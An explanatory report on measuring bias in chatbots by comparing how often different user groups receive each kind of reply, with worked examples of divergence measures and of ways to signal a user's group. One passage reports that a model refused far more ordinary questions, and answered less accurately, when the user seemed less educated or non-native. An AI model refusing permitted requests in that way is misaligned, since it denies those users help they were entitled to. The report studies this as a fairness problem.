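# Measuring bias in language models without correct answers: comparing response distributions across user groups

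## What can be measured when there is no answer key

An evaluator can test a language model for bias without a list of correct answers by comparing its response distributions across user groups. The evaluator sends the model the same request many times, as if it came from different groups of users, sorts the replies into categories, and measures how much the proportions differ between groups. In many other tests, the evaluator marks each answer right or wrong and compares the groups' scores.

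Exams cover only part of what people do with language models. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests to ChatGPT, writing 21% and coding help 4.6%. Advice and writing are therefore about half of all requests, and most of those have no right answer to mark against. An earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), found that practical guidance, writing and seeking information accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Of these three uses, only seeking information regularly has an answer that an evaluator could look up.

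### Why one pair of replies proves little

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software running it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, each a single draw from the model's distribution over replies to that prompt.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own models, describes a user who asks ChatGPT for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggests education projects in some replies and engineering projects in others, and the proportions shift with the user's name. If the name made no difference, and women and men both got each kind of project half the time, a random pair of replies, one to a woman and one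 to a man, would still have a 25% chance (½ × ½) of giving her education and him engineering. That pair matches a stereotype but isn't evidence of bias, because the reverse pair would be just as likely. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reverse pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones.

Models often give different answers when the same case is run twice. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent (a language model that triages patients, orders tests and prescribes) ten times on each of sixteen unchanged synthetic cases. Two runs of the same case disagreed on a given yes-or-no action in 8.7% of comparisons, and across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They also show that counting disagreements is a weak way to detect a real difference between groups. If a model chooses an action 50% of the time for one group and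 60% of the time for another, two runs within the same group disagree 50% or 48% of the time, which averages 49%. Two runs from different groups disagree 50% of the time. The ten-point gap raises the disagreement rate by only one point because the increase equals the square of the gap (0.1² = 0.01).

An evaluator can recover the whole ten points by estimating each of the two probabilities from many draws. In *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize pair-by-pair comparison of long free-text advice for the same reason, and they define fairness between two lists of responses instead of two responses. The object to study is therefore the response distribution, meaning the probabilities with which a model gives each category of response to a subgroup. A subgroup is a set of users who share one or more demographic attributes, such as Black women.

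### What accuracy needs

Accuracy-based fairness measures also need a ground-truth label, the known correct answer used to mark a response right or wrong. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) took BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from real Google searches, and used software to rewrite the questions in the grammar of six other varieties of English. Under the rules for African American English, for instance, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". The recorded answers stay the same, so both versions can be marked with the same key. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got 87.7% right in standard American English and 84.6% right in Singaporean English. Because the correct answers are known, an evaluator can tell that the model did 3.1 percentage points worse in Singaporean English.

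The formal criteria in the fairness literature also depend on correct answers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires a prediction to be independent of group among people with the same true outcome. A lender meets this criterion if it approves the same share of each group among borrowers who would repay, and the same share of each group among those who would default. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) defines equality of accuracy as equally accurate predictions across groups. Computing either measure requires knowing who repaid.

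When someone asks whether to leave a job, or asks for a bedtime story, there is no correct answer to check the reply against. Two replies can differ completely and both be good. Pan and colleagues study only multiple-choice questions and leave open-ended responses to later work.

Having people or another language model grade each reply for quality partly makes up for the lack of an answer key. Eloundou and colleagues used a language model as the grader and found no statistically significant difference between genders in measures such as accuracy and clarity. But when the grader compared pairs of replies for harmful gender stereotypes, the average rating for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2% on requests to write a story. Replies can evidently get equal grades and still differ in content, and a comparison of distributions can detect that difference.

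### The user who asks and the person described

Work on bias in language models mixes two situations that should be treated separately. Eloundou and colleagues use "first-person fairness" for fairness to the chatbot's user, such as someone writing a résumé with it. They use "third-person fairness" for fairness to people whom the system ranks or judges, as in loan approval or hiring. A job applicant, for example, may never learn that an employer fed their résumé to a chatbot.

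Much of the literature studies bias toward the person described in a prompt rather than the person writing it. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, survey tests in which the evaluator asks for a reference letter for Kelly and another for Joseph, or for a story about an Asian woman and another about a White man. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models written cases of patients in pain, varied the patient's race and sex, and compared the pain ratings and opioid decisions. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. This result is reassuring about patients described in a clinician's notes, at least for pain ratings, where they could bound possible differences more tightly than for opioid decisions. It does not show whether a Black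 woman who asks a chatbot about her own pain gets the same advice as a White man.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models they tested scored significantly lower when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model of that year, also refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Unlike the accuracy result, the refusal result needs no answer key, because it compares two response distributions, each with the categories "refused" and "answered".

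One prompt can involve fairness both to the user and to the person they ask about. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, and the reply affects them both. A divergence is calculated the same way whichever name the evaluator varies, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whose treatment to measure. From here on, this report compares groups of users.

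### Two definitions of the divergence

Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, give the comparison a formal shape. A task *t* is the underlying request. A subgroup *g* is one of the groups into which the evaluator has divided the users. Because people word the same request differently, the prompt is a random quantity, X(*t*, *g*): whatever a member of *g* might type in order to get *t* done. The model's response to it is Y. The distribution of responses to one task and one subgroup then has two factors, summed over all possible prompts *x*:

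P(Y = y | *t*, *g*) = Σₓ P(X = x | *t*, *g*) · P(Y = y | X = x)

The first factor describes the users and how they phrase the task. The other describes the model, and *g* does not appear in it. A model has no access to a user's group except through its input, so any difference between groups must enter through a cue: a name, a dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit statement. (For this to hold, *x* has to include everything the model reads, a stored name as well as the typed message.)

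For a fixed task, the divergence between subgroups *g* and *g′* is

D(*t*) = d( P(Y | *t*, *g*), P(Y | *t*, *g′*) )

where d is some measure of distance between distributions, such as Jensen-Shannon divergence or total variation distance, that equals zero when the two are identical. Zhong and colleagues call this quantity "cross-group consistency", a confusing name for something that grows as the responses become less consistent; "cross-group divergence" is clearer. They present the definition in their discussion of labelled data, but no label appears in the formula. An evaluator without an answer key can use it just as well, provided that they know which prompts belong to the same task.

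Zhong and colleagues measure variation within a group separately, by the entropy of the response, which is how uncertain the response remains once the prompt is fixed. In the imaginary ECE case, where a coin toss decides whether each person gets education or engineering projects, this entropy is as high as two categories allow, but D(*t*) is zero.

For data without labels they offer another definition, which leaves the task out:

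D = d( P(Y | *g*), P(Y | *g′*) )

Here the evaluator puts all the responses that a subgroup received into one heap and compares the heaps. This is a pooled divergence. Zhong and colleagues read a large value as a sign that the model responds differently to the same underlying task depending on who wrote the prompt. That reading follows from D(*t*), but for the pooled version it needs an extra premise, because the heap depends on what people asked:

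P(Y | *g*) = Σₜ P(*t* | *g*) · P(Y | *t*, *g*)

If one user group asks for recipes more often and another for legal advice, the distributions of responses they receive will differ even when the model treats any given request the same way for both groups.

### Statistical parity, the older idea

Comparing distributions across groups predates chatbots. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of companies that decide which credit card offer to show each website visitor. It describes a classifier as a randomized mapping from individuals to distributions over outcomes, so each visitor has some probability of seeing each offer. The classifier satisfies statistical parity up to bias ε if the total variation distance between two groups' average distributions is at most ε. With prompts in place of visitors and response categories in place of offers, this distance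 is the pooled divergence. If ε is 0.05, the probability of any outcome, or any combination of outcomes, differs by at most five percentage points between the groups.

Dwork and colleagues considered parity insufficient, and their main proposal was that similar individuals should get similar distributions. A publicly debated metric defines how similar two individuals are for a given task. Ideally that metric expresses ground truth; otherwise it is society's best approximation. D(*t*) is closer in spirit to this proposal than to parity. Calling two prompts versions of one task puts them at distance zero, and the proposal then requires identical response distributions. A judgement about similarity, which somebody has to defend, therefore partly replaces the answer key.

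Whether parity applies to chatbots is open to dispute. Eloundou and colleagues argue that it makes sense only where there is a classification decision, and a chatbot that writes a story has not classified anybody. An evaluator can sort the responses into categories, but that classification is the evaluator's rather than the model's, so the result depends on how the evaluator sorted them.

The known weaknesses of parity also apply here. Hardt and colleagues, who call it demographic parity, point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting the same percentage of each group, even if it accepted qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. A chatbot could likewise recommend seeing a doctor to 30% of women and 30% of men, but pick the right 30% only among the men. Dwork and colleagues add that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets. Suppose,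 with invented numbers and four subgroups of equal size, that a chatbot suggests engineering to 80% of Black women, 20% of White women, 20% of Black men and 80% of White men. The rate is 50% for women, men, Black users and White users, so the 60-point gap between subgroups appears only when race and gender are considered together.

### What the measurement assumes

An evaluator who wants to read a divergence as evidence of biased treatment has to assume the following.

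1. The groups ask the same things, and in the same proportions.
2. Within a task, the prompts from different groups mean the same and differ only in wording or in some other cue.
3. The cue stands for the group, so that what the model does with a name or a dialect is what it would do with the people who have that name or speak that way.
4. The categories keep what matters, and two responses share a category only if the difference between them is unimportant.
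5. The sample is large enough for a real gap to stand out from the variation between repeated draws.
6. The groups ought to get the same responses in the first place.

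## Choosing between Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation

The evaluator chooses the distance, d, in the definition of D(*t*). For data without labels, Zhong and colleagues suggest either Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) or total variation distance (TV). Both reach their maximum when two groups never receive the same response, but below that maximum, the choice of distance can change which of two gaps is larger.

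The "ece" request from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. When Eloundou and colleagues sent the prompt "suggest 5 simple projects for ece" under two stored names, ChatGPT's replies divided as follows:

| Stored name | Education | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony | 5% | 95% |
| Ashley | 48% | 52% |
| Midpoint of the two | 26.5% | 73.5% |

The midpoint, which we need to calculate JSD, is the average of the two rows above it. The gap between the names is unusually large. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall.

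### Why Kullback-Leibler divergence breaks down

JSD is a repaired version of an older quantity, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same response categories y, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log₂( P(y) / Q(y) )

The logarithm compares how likely a response is under P and under Q, and the sum averages this comparison over responses drawn from P. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. If P is Anthony's distribution and Q is Ashley's, the education term is 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.48) = −0.163 and the engineering term is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.52) = 0.826, which add up to 0.66 bits. Exchanging the names gives 1.11 bits. An evaluator who wants one number must therefore make the measure symmetric, and *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) lists several ways to do it. Adding the two values gives the Jeffreys divergence, 1.78 bits, and averaging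 them gives 0.89 bits.

Symmetry alone doesn't fix the more serious fault, which is that the Kullback-Leibler divergence can be infinite even when two distributions are nearly the same. Suppose ChatGPT asked "Which ECE do you mean?" in 1% of its replies to Ashley and never in its replies to Anthony. The divergence of Ashley's distribution from Anthony's would then contain the term 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0), which is infinite and makes the total infinite.

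A response with a probability of 1% is missing from 37% of samples of 100 replies, so a model that treats both groups identically can still produce an infinite estimate. Evaluators sometimes replace the missing response's zero probability with a small positive number, but the result then depends on their arbitrary choice of number. The response adds 0.03 bits to the estimate if the number is one in a thousand, and 0.27 bits if it is one in ten billion.

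### Total variation and the best guesser

TV avoids the problem because it subtracts probabilities instead of dividing them:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

For Anthony and Ashley, TV is ½ × (0.43 + 0.43) = 0.43. The factor of one half prevents double counting, since every percentage point one category gains is lost by another. As in the definition of statistical parity, TV also limits the difference in probability for any combination of responses, here to at most 43 percentage points.

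Another way to read TV is as a guessing game. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between Anthony and Ashley, sends the prompt under that name and shows the reply to a guesser who knows both distributions. The best strategy is to name whichever user is more likely to get that kind of reply: Ashley for education, Anthony for engineering. It succeeds with probability ½ × 0.48 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.715. In general the best guesser's success rate is

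½ Σ max( P(y), Q(y) ) = (1 + TV) / 2

because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. A TV of zero leaves the guesser at 50%, no better than the coin, and a TV of 1 allows a perfect score.

Because the formula assumes a fair coin, it describes a balanced test of the model, not the chance that an outsider could identify a real user's group from a reply. If only one user in ten were an Ashley, a guesser who always answered "Anthony" would be right 90% of the time without reading the reply, and making the best use of it would raise that only to 90.3%.

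With only two categories, TV also matches the net stereotype rate that Eloundou and colleagues calculate. If replies to the two names are drawn independently, Ashley gets education and Anthony engineering in 0.48 × 0.95 = 45.6% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.52 × 0.05 = 2.6% of pairs. The difference is 43%, so the net rate equals TV, provided that the grader rates every such pair as a stereotype. Exchanging the names would change the net rate to −43% but leave TV at 0.43. An evaluator who reports TV or JSD should include the underlying shares, because readers can't tell from either number which group got which response more often.

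### Jensen-Shannon divergence as information

JSD compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2, instead of with the other distribution:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Any response that either group gets has positive probability under M, so the division by zero cannot occur. The calculation for the two names is as follows.

KL(Anthony‖M) = 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.265) + 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.735) = 0.231

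KL(Ashley‖M) = 0.48 × log₂(0.48/0.265) + 0.52 × log₂(0.52/0.735) = 0.152

JSD = ½ × (0.231 + 0.152) = 0.19 bits

These figures use an education share of 48% for Ashley, based on the order of the labels in the published diagram. If the share were 52%, JSD would be 0.22 bits and TV would be 0.47.

*Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016), a cosmology paper that needed the same tool, credits JSD to a 1991 paper by Jianhua Lin. The name comes from the mathematics: as *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions* (2020) explains, applying Jensen's inequality to Shannon entropy proves that the divergence is never negative. Shannon entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty of a distribution in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. In terms of entropy,

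JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

so JSD is the amount by which mixing the two groups' responses together increases uncertainty. The cosmology paper shows that this equals the mutual information between a response and the group it came from. In other words, JSD is how much one response reveals, on average, about the user's group when both groups are equally likely.

The guessing game shows where the 0.19 bits come from. Before the reply, Anthony and Ashley are equally likely, so the guesser's uncertainty is 1 bit. An education reply makes Ashley 91% likely and cuts the uncertainty to 0.45 bits. An engineering reply makes Anthony only 65% likely, which leaves 0.94 bits. Education replies make up 26.5% of all replies, so the average uncertainty afterwards is 0.265 × 0.45 + 0.735 × 0.94 = 0.81 bits, which is 0.19 bits less than before the reply.

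### What a divergence implies about accuracy

TV can also limit how unequal a model's accuracy could be, even when nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose that some set of responses, C, is correct for a given task, and that it is the same set for both groups. A group's accuracy is the total probability of the responses in C, so the accuracy gap is the sum of P(y) − Q(y) over that set. The sum is largest when C contains every response that is more common in the first group and none that is more common in the second. All the differences together add up to zero, so the positive ones make up half of the total absolute difference, and that half is TV. Whatever C is,

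|accuracy for *g* − accuracy for *g′*| ≤ TV

In an invented example, tenants ask a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept their deposit, and it advises them to sue, write a formal letter or let it go. Group A gets these answers 10%, 50% and 40% of the time, and group B 0%, 40% and 60%. TV is 0.20, so the accuracy gap between the groups can't exceed 20 points, whichever answers a lawyer later judges to be good advice. If only the letter were good advice, the gap would be 10 points. If suing and writing were both acceptable, group A would get good advice 60% of the time and group B 40%, a gap of the full 20 points.

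The same limit applies to partial credit. If each response has a quality score from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on the user's group, the two groups' average scores can differ by at most TV. On a scale from 0 to 10, they can differ by at most ten times TV.

The bound depends on several conditions, and the easiest to overlook is that the same answers must be correct for everyone. Suppose that Ashley teaches small children and Anthony studies circuits. Ashley then gets the right kind of project 48% of the time and Anthony 95% of the time, a gap of 47 points, although TV is only 0.43. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5 simple projects" to "some simple projects", both names got 5% education projects and 95% engineering projects. TV is then zero, yet Ashley would get the right kind of project 5% of the time and Anthony 95% of the time.

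All responses within a category must also be equally correct. If Ashley's engineering projects had many wiring errors and Anthony's were sound, a count of education and engineering replies would not show the difference, and the accuracy gap could exceed the TV calculated from that count.

The bound holds for each task, and therefore for averages over the same set of tasks, but it can fail when the divergence is computed on responses pooled across tasks. Suppose there are two equally common yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. If a model answers both correctly for one group and both incorrectly for the other, each group receives 50% yes and 50% no, so the pooled TV is zero even though the accuracy gap is 100 percentage points.

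### How the two measures relate

Some published evaluations give only JSD, so it helps to know what that implies about TV. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves a bound in each direction. In the notation used here, they are

JSD in bits ≤ TV

JSD in nats ≥ TV² / 2

Natural logarithms give values in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Corander, Remes and Koski's *On the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance for categorical probability distributions* also uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating KL divergence to TV, to derive bounds in terms of the squared variation distance.

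In the "ece" example, the JSD of 0.19 bits alone implies that TV is at least 0.19. Converting the JSD to 0.133 nats and rearranging the other bound gives a maximum TV of √(2 × 0.133) = 0.52. The true value is 0.43. The upper bound means that accuracy can differ by at most 52 points between the two users if the same answers are correct for both. But the range of possible TV values is wide, and publishing TV as well would give readers the exact value without this calculation.

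The lower bound on JSD depends on the square of TV, so a small JSD can correspond to an important difference between groups. If a model recommends a lawyer to 50% of one group and 60% of another, TV is 0.10 and JSD is 0.0073 bits. If the shares are 50% and 51%, TV falls to a tenth of that, 0.01, and JSD to about a hundredth, 0.00007 bits. In the first case, the model tells ten more people per hundred in the second group to see a lawyer, which may matter a good deal, even though 0.007 bits looks negligible to a reader used to percentages.

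JSD also gives more weight than TV to responses that only one group gets. TV is larger for a gap between 50% and 60% than for a gap between 0% and 6% (0.10 against 0.06), but JSD is about four times as large for the gap between 0% and 6% (0.031 bits against 0.0073). This is because a response found in only one group identifies the user's group with certainty, whereas a response that both groups often get is weak evidence either way. JSD is therefore useful to an evaluator who worries about a rare refusal or warning that only one group receives, although it doesn't measure whether that response does any harm.

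The deposit example shows that TV can stay the same when merging categories hides advice that only one group receives. Only group A is ever told that it could sue. If the evaluator merges "sue" and "write a letter" into one category, "take action", JSD drops from 0.069 to 0.029 bits, but TV stays at 0.20 because both kinds of advice were more common in group A. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* notes that merging categories never increases an f-divergence, the family that includes both TV and JSD.

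For most purposes, TV is the better measure to report first. It is in percentage points, it puts a direct upper bound on the accuracy gap, and readers can check it by hand. JSD is a good second measure, especially when some responses are rare.

### Bits, nats and square roots

JSD is awkward to use with three or more groups because, unlike an ordinary distance, the JSD between two groups can be larger than the sum of their JSDs from a third. Suppose one group always gets engineering projects, another always gets education projects, and a third gets each half the time. The JSD between the third group and either of the others is 0.31 bits, but the JSD between those two is 1 bit, more than 0.31 + 0.31.

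Taking the square root of JSD solves this, because the detour becomes 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12, longer than the direct distance of 1. In *A new metric for probability distributions*, Endres and Schindelin (2003) introduced a close relative of JSD that is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only for identical distributions and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. The cosmology paper credits them with the result that the square root of JSD is a metric. Many authors call this square root the Jensen-Shannon distance. TV is already a metric. In the same example, its detour is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the direct distance.

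The price is a good deal of confusion, because "Jensen-Shannon" can now refer to four different numbers for the same data:

| Quantity | Anthony and Ashley | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| JSD in bits | 0.192 | 1 |
| JSD in nats | 0.133 | 0.693 |
| Square root of JSD in bits | 0.438 | 1 |
| Square root of JSD in nats | 0.364 | 0.833 |

The function `jensenshannon` in SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, returns the square root of the JSD and uses natural logarithms by default. To get the JSD in bits, the user has to set the base to 2 and square the result. One example in the documentation compares a group that always gets one response with a group that gets two responses equally often. The output is 0.4645, but the JSD is 0.31 bits. An evaluator who skipped both steps would report 0.36 for Anthony and Ashley, almost twice the correct 0.19.

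Mistaking nats for bits can also produce a false upper limit on TV. When JSD is in bits, TV is at most √(1.386 × JSD). Putting the value in nats, 0.133, into that formula gives a limit of 0.429, but the true TV is 0.43. The error is tiny in this case, but TV should never exceed the limit.

### When the responses have an order

TV and JSD treat categories as labels with no order or distance between them. This suits education and engineering projects but is a poor fit for amounts of money. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary a new hire at Google should request. In one version of the prompt, the user is the new hire and states their own pronouns. In another, the user is the hiring manager and gives the new hire's pronouns. The request has no known correct answer, partly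 because the answer depends on how aggressively to negotiate. Geiger and colleagues sent 98,800 prompts to each model version and found statistically significant differences by gender in all four, though smaller than those for the other attributes they tested. The largest gaps were between model versions and between the employee's and the employer's prompts.

Suppose a model tells half of the women to ask for a salary of $140,000 and half to ask for $150,000, while it tells half of the men to ask for $141,000 and half to ask for $151,000. No woman gets the same answer as any man, so TV is 1 and JSD is 1 bit, the maximum for both. They would be just as high if the men's figures were $190,000 and $200,000. Sorting the salaries into bands helps only a little. With bands of $10,000, answers of $149,900 and $150,100 fall into different categories, while $140,000 and $149,900 count as the same.

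Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, takes the size of the differences into account. If one distribution were a pile of earth, it would be the average distance the earth had to move to form the other distribution, with as little movement as possible. For two equally large sets of numbers, we can calculate it by sorting both sets, pairing the numbers in order from lowest to highest, and averaging the absolute differences within the pairs. In the salary example, it is $1,000 in the first case and $50,000 in the second.

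Urgency ratings raise the same issue. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice has four levels: (1) rest at home, (2) see a doctor this week, (3) see a doctor today and (4) call an ambulance. One group always gets level 3, and another gets it 80% of the time. If the other 20% of replies are level 2, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 levels. If they are level 1, it is 0.4 levels. TV is 0.20 and JSD is 0.11 bits in both cases, although telling someone who needs a doctor today to rest at home is a much worse error than telling them to see one this week.

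A difference in means is often enough, and its sign shows which group gets higher levels on average. Its size equals the Wasserstein distance whenever one group's answers are at least as high as the other's at every percentile. Otherwise, differences in opposite directions partly or fully cancel out in the means. If one group always gets level 2 and another gets level 1 and level 3 equally often, the means are identical, but the Wasserstein distance is one level.

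To compute Wasserstein distance on ratings, somebody has to decide how far apart the levels are. Numbering them from 1 to 4 implies that the step from "this week" to "today" is as large as the step from "today" to an ambulance. A doctor might well disagree, and different spacing would change the result. TV requires no such decision, and it also limits the Wasserstein distance, which can never exceed TV multiplied by the length of the scale. With a TV of 0.20 and three steps from lowest to highest, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.6 levels.

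A model may refuse to name a salary or lecture on negotiation instead, leaving no amount to compare. Geiger and colleagues checked whether each version gave a valid, well-formed answer before they compared the amounts. An evaluator can similarly use TV to compare how often each group gets a usable number, and Wasserstein distance or a difference in means to compare the numbers. Counting refusals as $0 would be a mistake, because a few of them could outweigh any real difference in the advice.

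## Signalling the user's group while keeping the request the same

To estimate D(*t*), the evaluator needs prompts for one task that differ only in what they reveal about the user. No method quite achieves this. The evaluator can keep the request word for word and add a stored name, a statement of identity or an earlier conversation, but this surrounds the request with other text. Or the evaluator can change the wording by translating the request into a dialect, having another model imitate the group or using prompts from real users. This is closer to how people reveal who they are, but it can also change the request's meaning.

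### Names and statements of identity

Some chatbots store a user's name and pass it to the model with every message. An evaluator can therefore send the same real prompt under many names. Eloundou and colleagues draw each name at random from a set of names typical of the group. The set needs more than one name because, as Young and Matthews point out, the effect of a single name's peculiarities can't be distinguished from an effect of the group.

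Names also suggest things other than race and gender, such as social class. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) took 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three published lists. One list's names for White men include Yitzchok, Boruch and Kacper, and its names for Black men include Mamadou and Ibrahima, so a model could be responding to religion or to a family's country of origin.

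For some groups there are no suitable names. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) chose names from North Carolina's voter records for which 90% of the people with the name belonged to the intended group. They couldn't do this for non-binary people, so they used names that don't clearly indicate one gender and called the group "unisex" instead.

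A statement such as "I am a woman" makes the user's group explicit, but it can change what the user seems to want. Weeber and colleagues compared names, statements and earlier conversations on seven models and eight sets of questions. They looked for differences by age, gender and race, giving 24 combinations of question set and attribute. A name in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) produced a significant difference in one combination, while a statement in the user's message did so in 20.

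Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat such a statement as a sign that the user wants personalized advice. That is a reasonable reading when someone writes "I am 60" before asking what salary to request. The statement arguably changes the meaning of the request even though the request's wording stays the same, so it isn't clear that a different answer is biased. A note in the chatbot's memory should imply this less strongly, because the user didn't type it for that request.

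Young and Matthews expected explicit labels to have the opposite effect, because models might suppress a bias when a case states the patient's race and show it only when a name hints at the patient's race. With the clinical cases in their first study, they found no significant difference with either cue after correcting for multiple testing.

### Earlier conversations

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) places a real conversation before each request. The conversations come from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people of known age, gender and ethnicity talked to 21 language models. Each of the 8,011 conversations ends with a new user message taken from a fixed set of questions, with roughly 100 in each of five areas: medical advice, legal information, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. The right answers should not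 depend on who asks, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions.

The answer to each question is yes, no or a dollar figure. For the yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues read the probability of each answer from two open models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. This gives the response distribution for a prompt without repeated sampling. This method works only for very short answers and when the evaluator has access to the model's probabilities.

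The paper reports two scores. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which the user's identity significantly predicts the answer (p < 0.05), and about 5% of questions would pass this test by chance. In some areas, sensitivity was above 50% for Black users compared with White users, and for women compared with men. Bias is a consistent lean in the answers across all the questions in an area. For salaries, the largest average gap was just over $400. Sensitivity can be high while bias is low because differences on individual questions partly cancel out, and because thousands of conversations are enough to make even a tiny difference statistically significant.

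The choice of questions probably raised sensitivity too. For medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues kept the version of each that the model was least certain about, so a small difference in the prompt could change the answer. The groups may also differ from what a reader would assume, since the vast majority of the Black participants are from Africa, although many of the questions concern American jobs, laws and benefits.

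Users' conversations differ in topic as well as writing style, and some users may state their identity outright. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment with other models and found that the topic of the conversation mattered more than the user's group. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, recommended salaries that differed by $1,483 on average between two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic, and by $1,508 if the users came from different groups. When the users had discussed different topics, the average difference was $1,677 within the same group and $1,681 between different groups. Coming from different groups therefore added at most $25 to the average difference, while discussing different topics added at least $173.

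Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and conversations about job hunting lowered it. Younger people discuss job hunting more often, so topic still affects some groups more than others. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of how people write has to match the conversations by topic. They should also remove any conversation containing facts relevant to the request, such as an illness mentioned before a medical question.

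For age, the direction of the gap seems to depend on the cue. Kearney and colleagues found that models recommended lower salaries to older users and were less likely to advise them to see a doctor. Weeber and colleagues used questions from the same benchmark and found the reverse when the prompt stated the user's age. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users and advised them to seek care over ten percentage points more often. The two studies also used different models, so the cue may not fully explain the difference.

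### Changing the wording

Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, translate prompts into African American English. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" became "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". The prompts are built from 546 phrases. A native speaker checked every translated phrase against its original for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped additions, and corrected two. A program then confirmed that the translated prompts kept every number and were about as long as the originals.

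This is a careful check, but it depends on one person's judgement, and small changes of meaning are easy to miss. In African American English, "done" before a verb usually marks something as completed, so a doctor might think the weight loss had stopped. The translations also changed Chicago to "Chi-Town", which makes the prompt more casual as well as changing its dialect.

Automatic checks can help detect changes in meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) translates a sentence into the other variety and back again (back-translation), then measures how similar the result is to the original. It also compares the sentiment of the two versions. Neither check is likely to detect a change from "two days" to "a few days" if the rest of the sentence stays the same.

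Ratings by native speakers are useful only if they cover whether a translation keeps the original meaning. For *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), speakers of African American English rated machine translations for fluency, coherence, understandability and overall quality. They also gave the better of two translation methods 7.97 out of 10 for realism. A translation could score well on all of these measures even if it changed the meaning of the question.

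An evaluator can also ask a language model to write as a member of the group would, and Zhong and colleagues use model-written paraphrases. Only the instructions keep the content the same, and the result may be a caricature. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models and found that they used the dialect's grammatical features too rarely and added stereotyped content in a very positive tone. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), however, Black Americans often saw more features of the dialect in the models' text than in text by real speakers. Both findings could be true if models replace grammar with conspicuous slang. Native speakers who reviewed synthetic dialogues for *DialectLLM* (2026) likewise objected to exaggerated and overly informal features, such as "youse". A model that responds differently to such prompts may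 be reacting to a stereotype that few real users resemble.

Text by real speakers avoids this. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* that most evaluations rely on synthetic, stylized or decontextualized data, and they use 100 excerpts from recorded conversations instead. But authentic text rarely comes in pairs. Two real users who ask about a rent increase will have different leases and live in different cities, and the right advice may differ for those reasons. One remedy is to give people from each group the same facts and ask them to write the request in their own words. Readers who don't know the writers' groups can then check that no facts were omitted or added.

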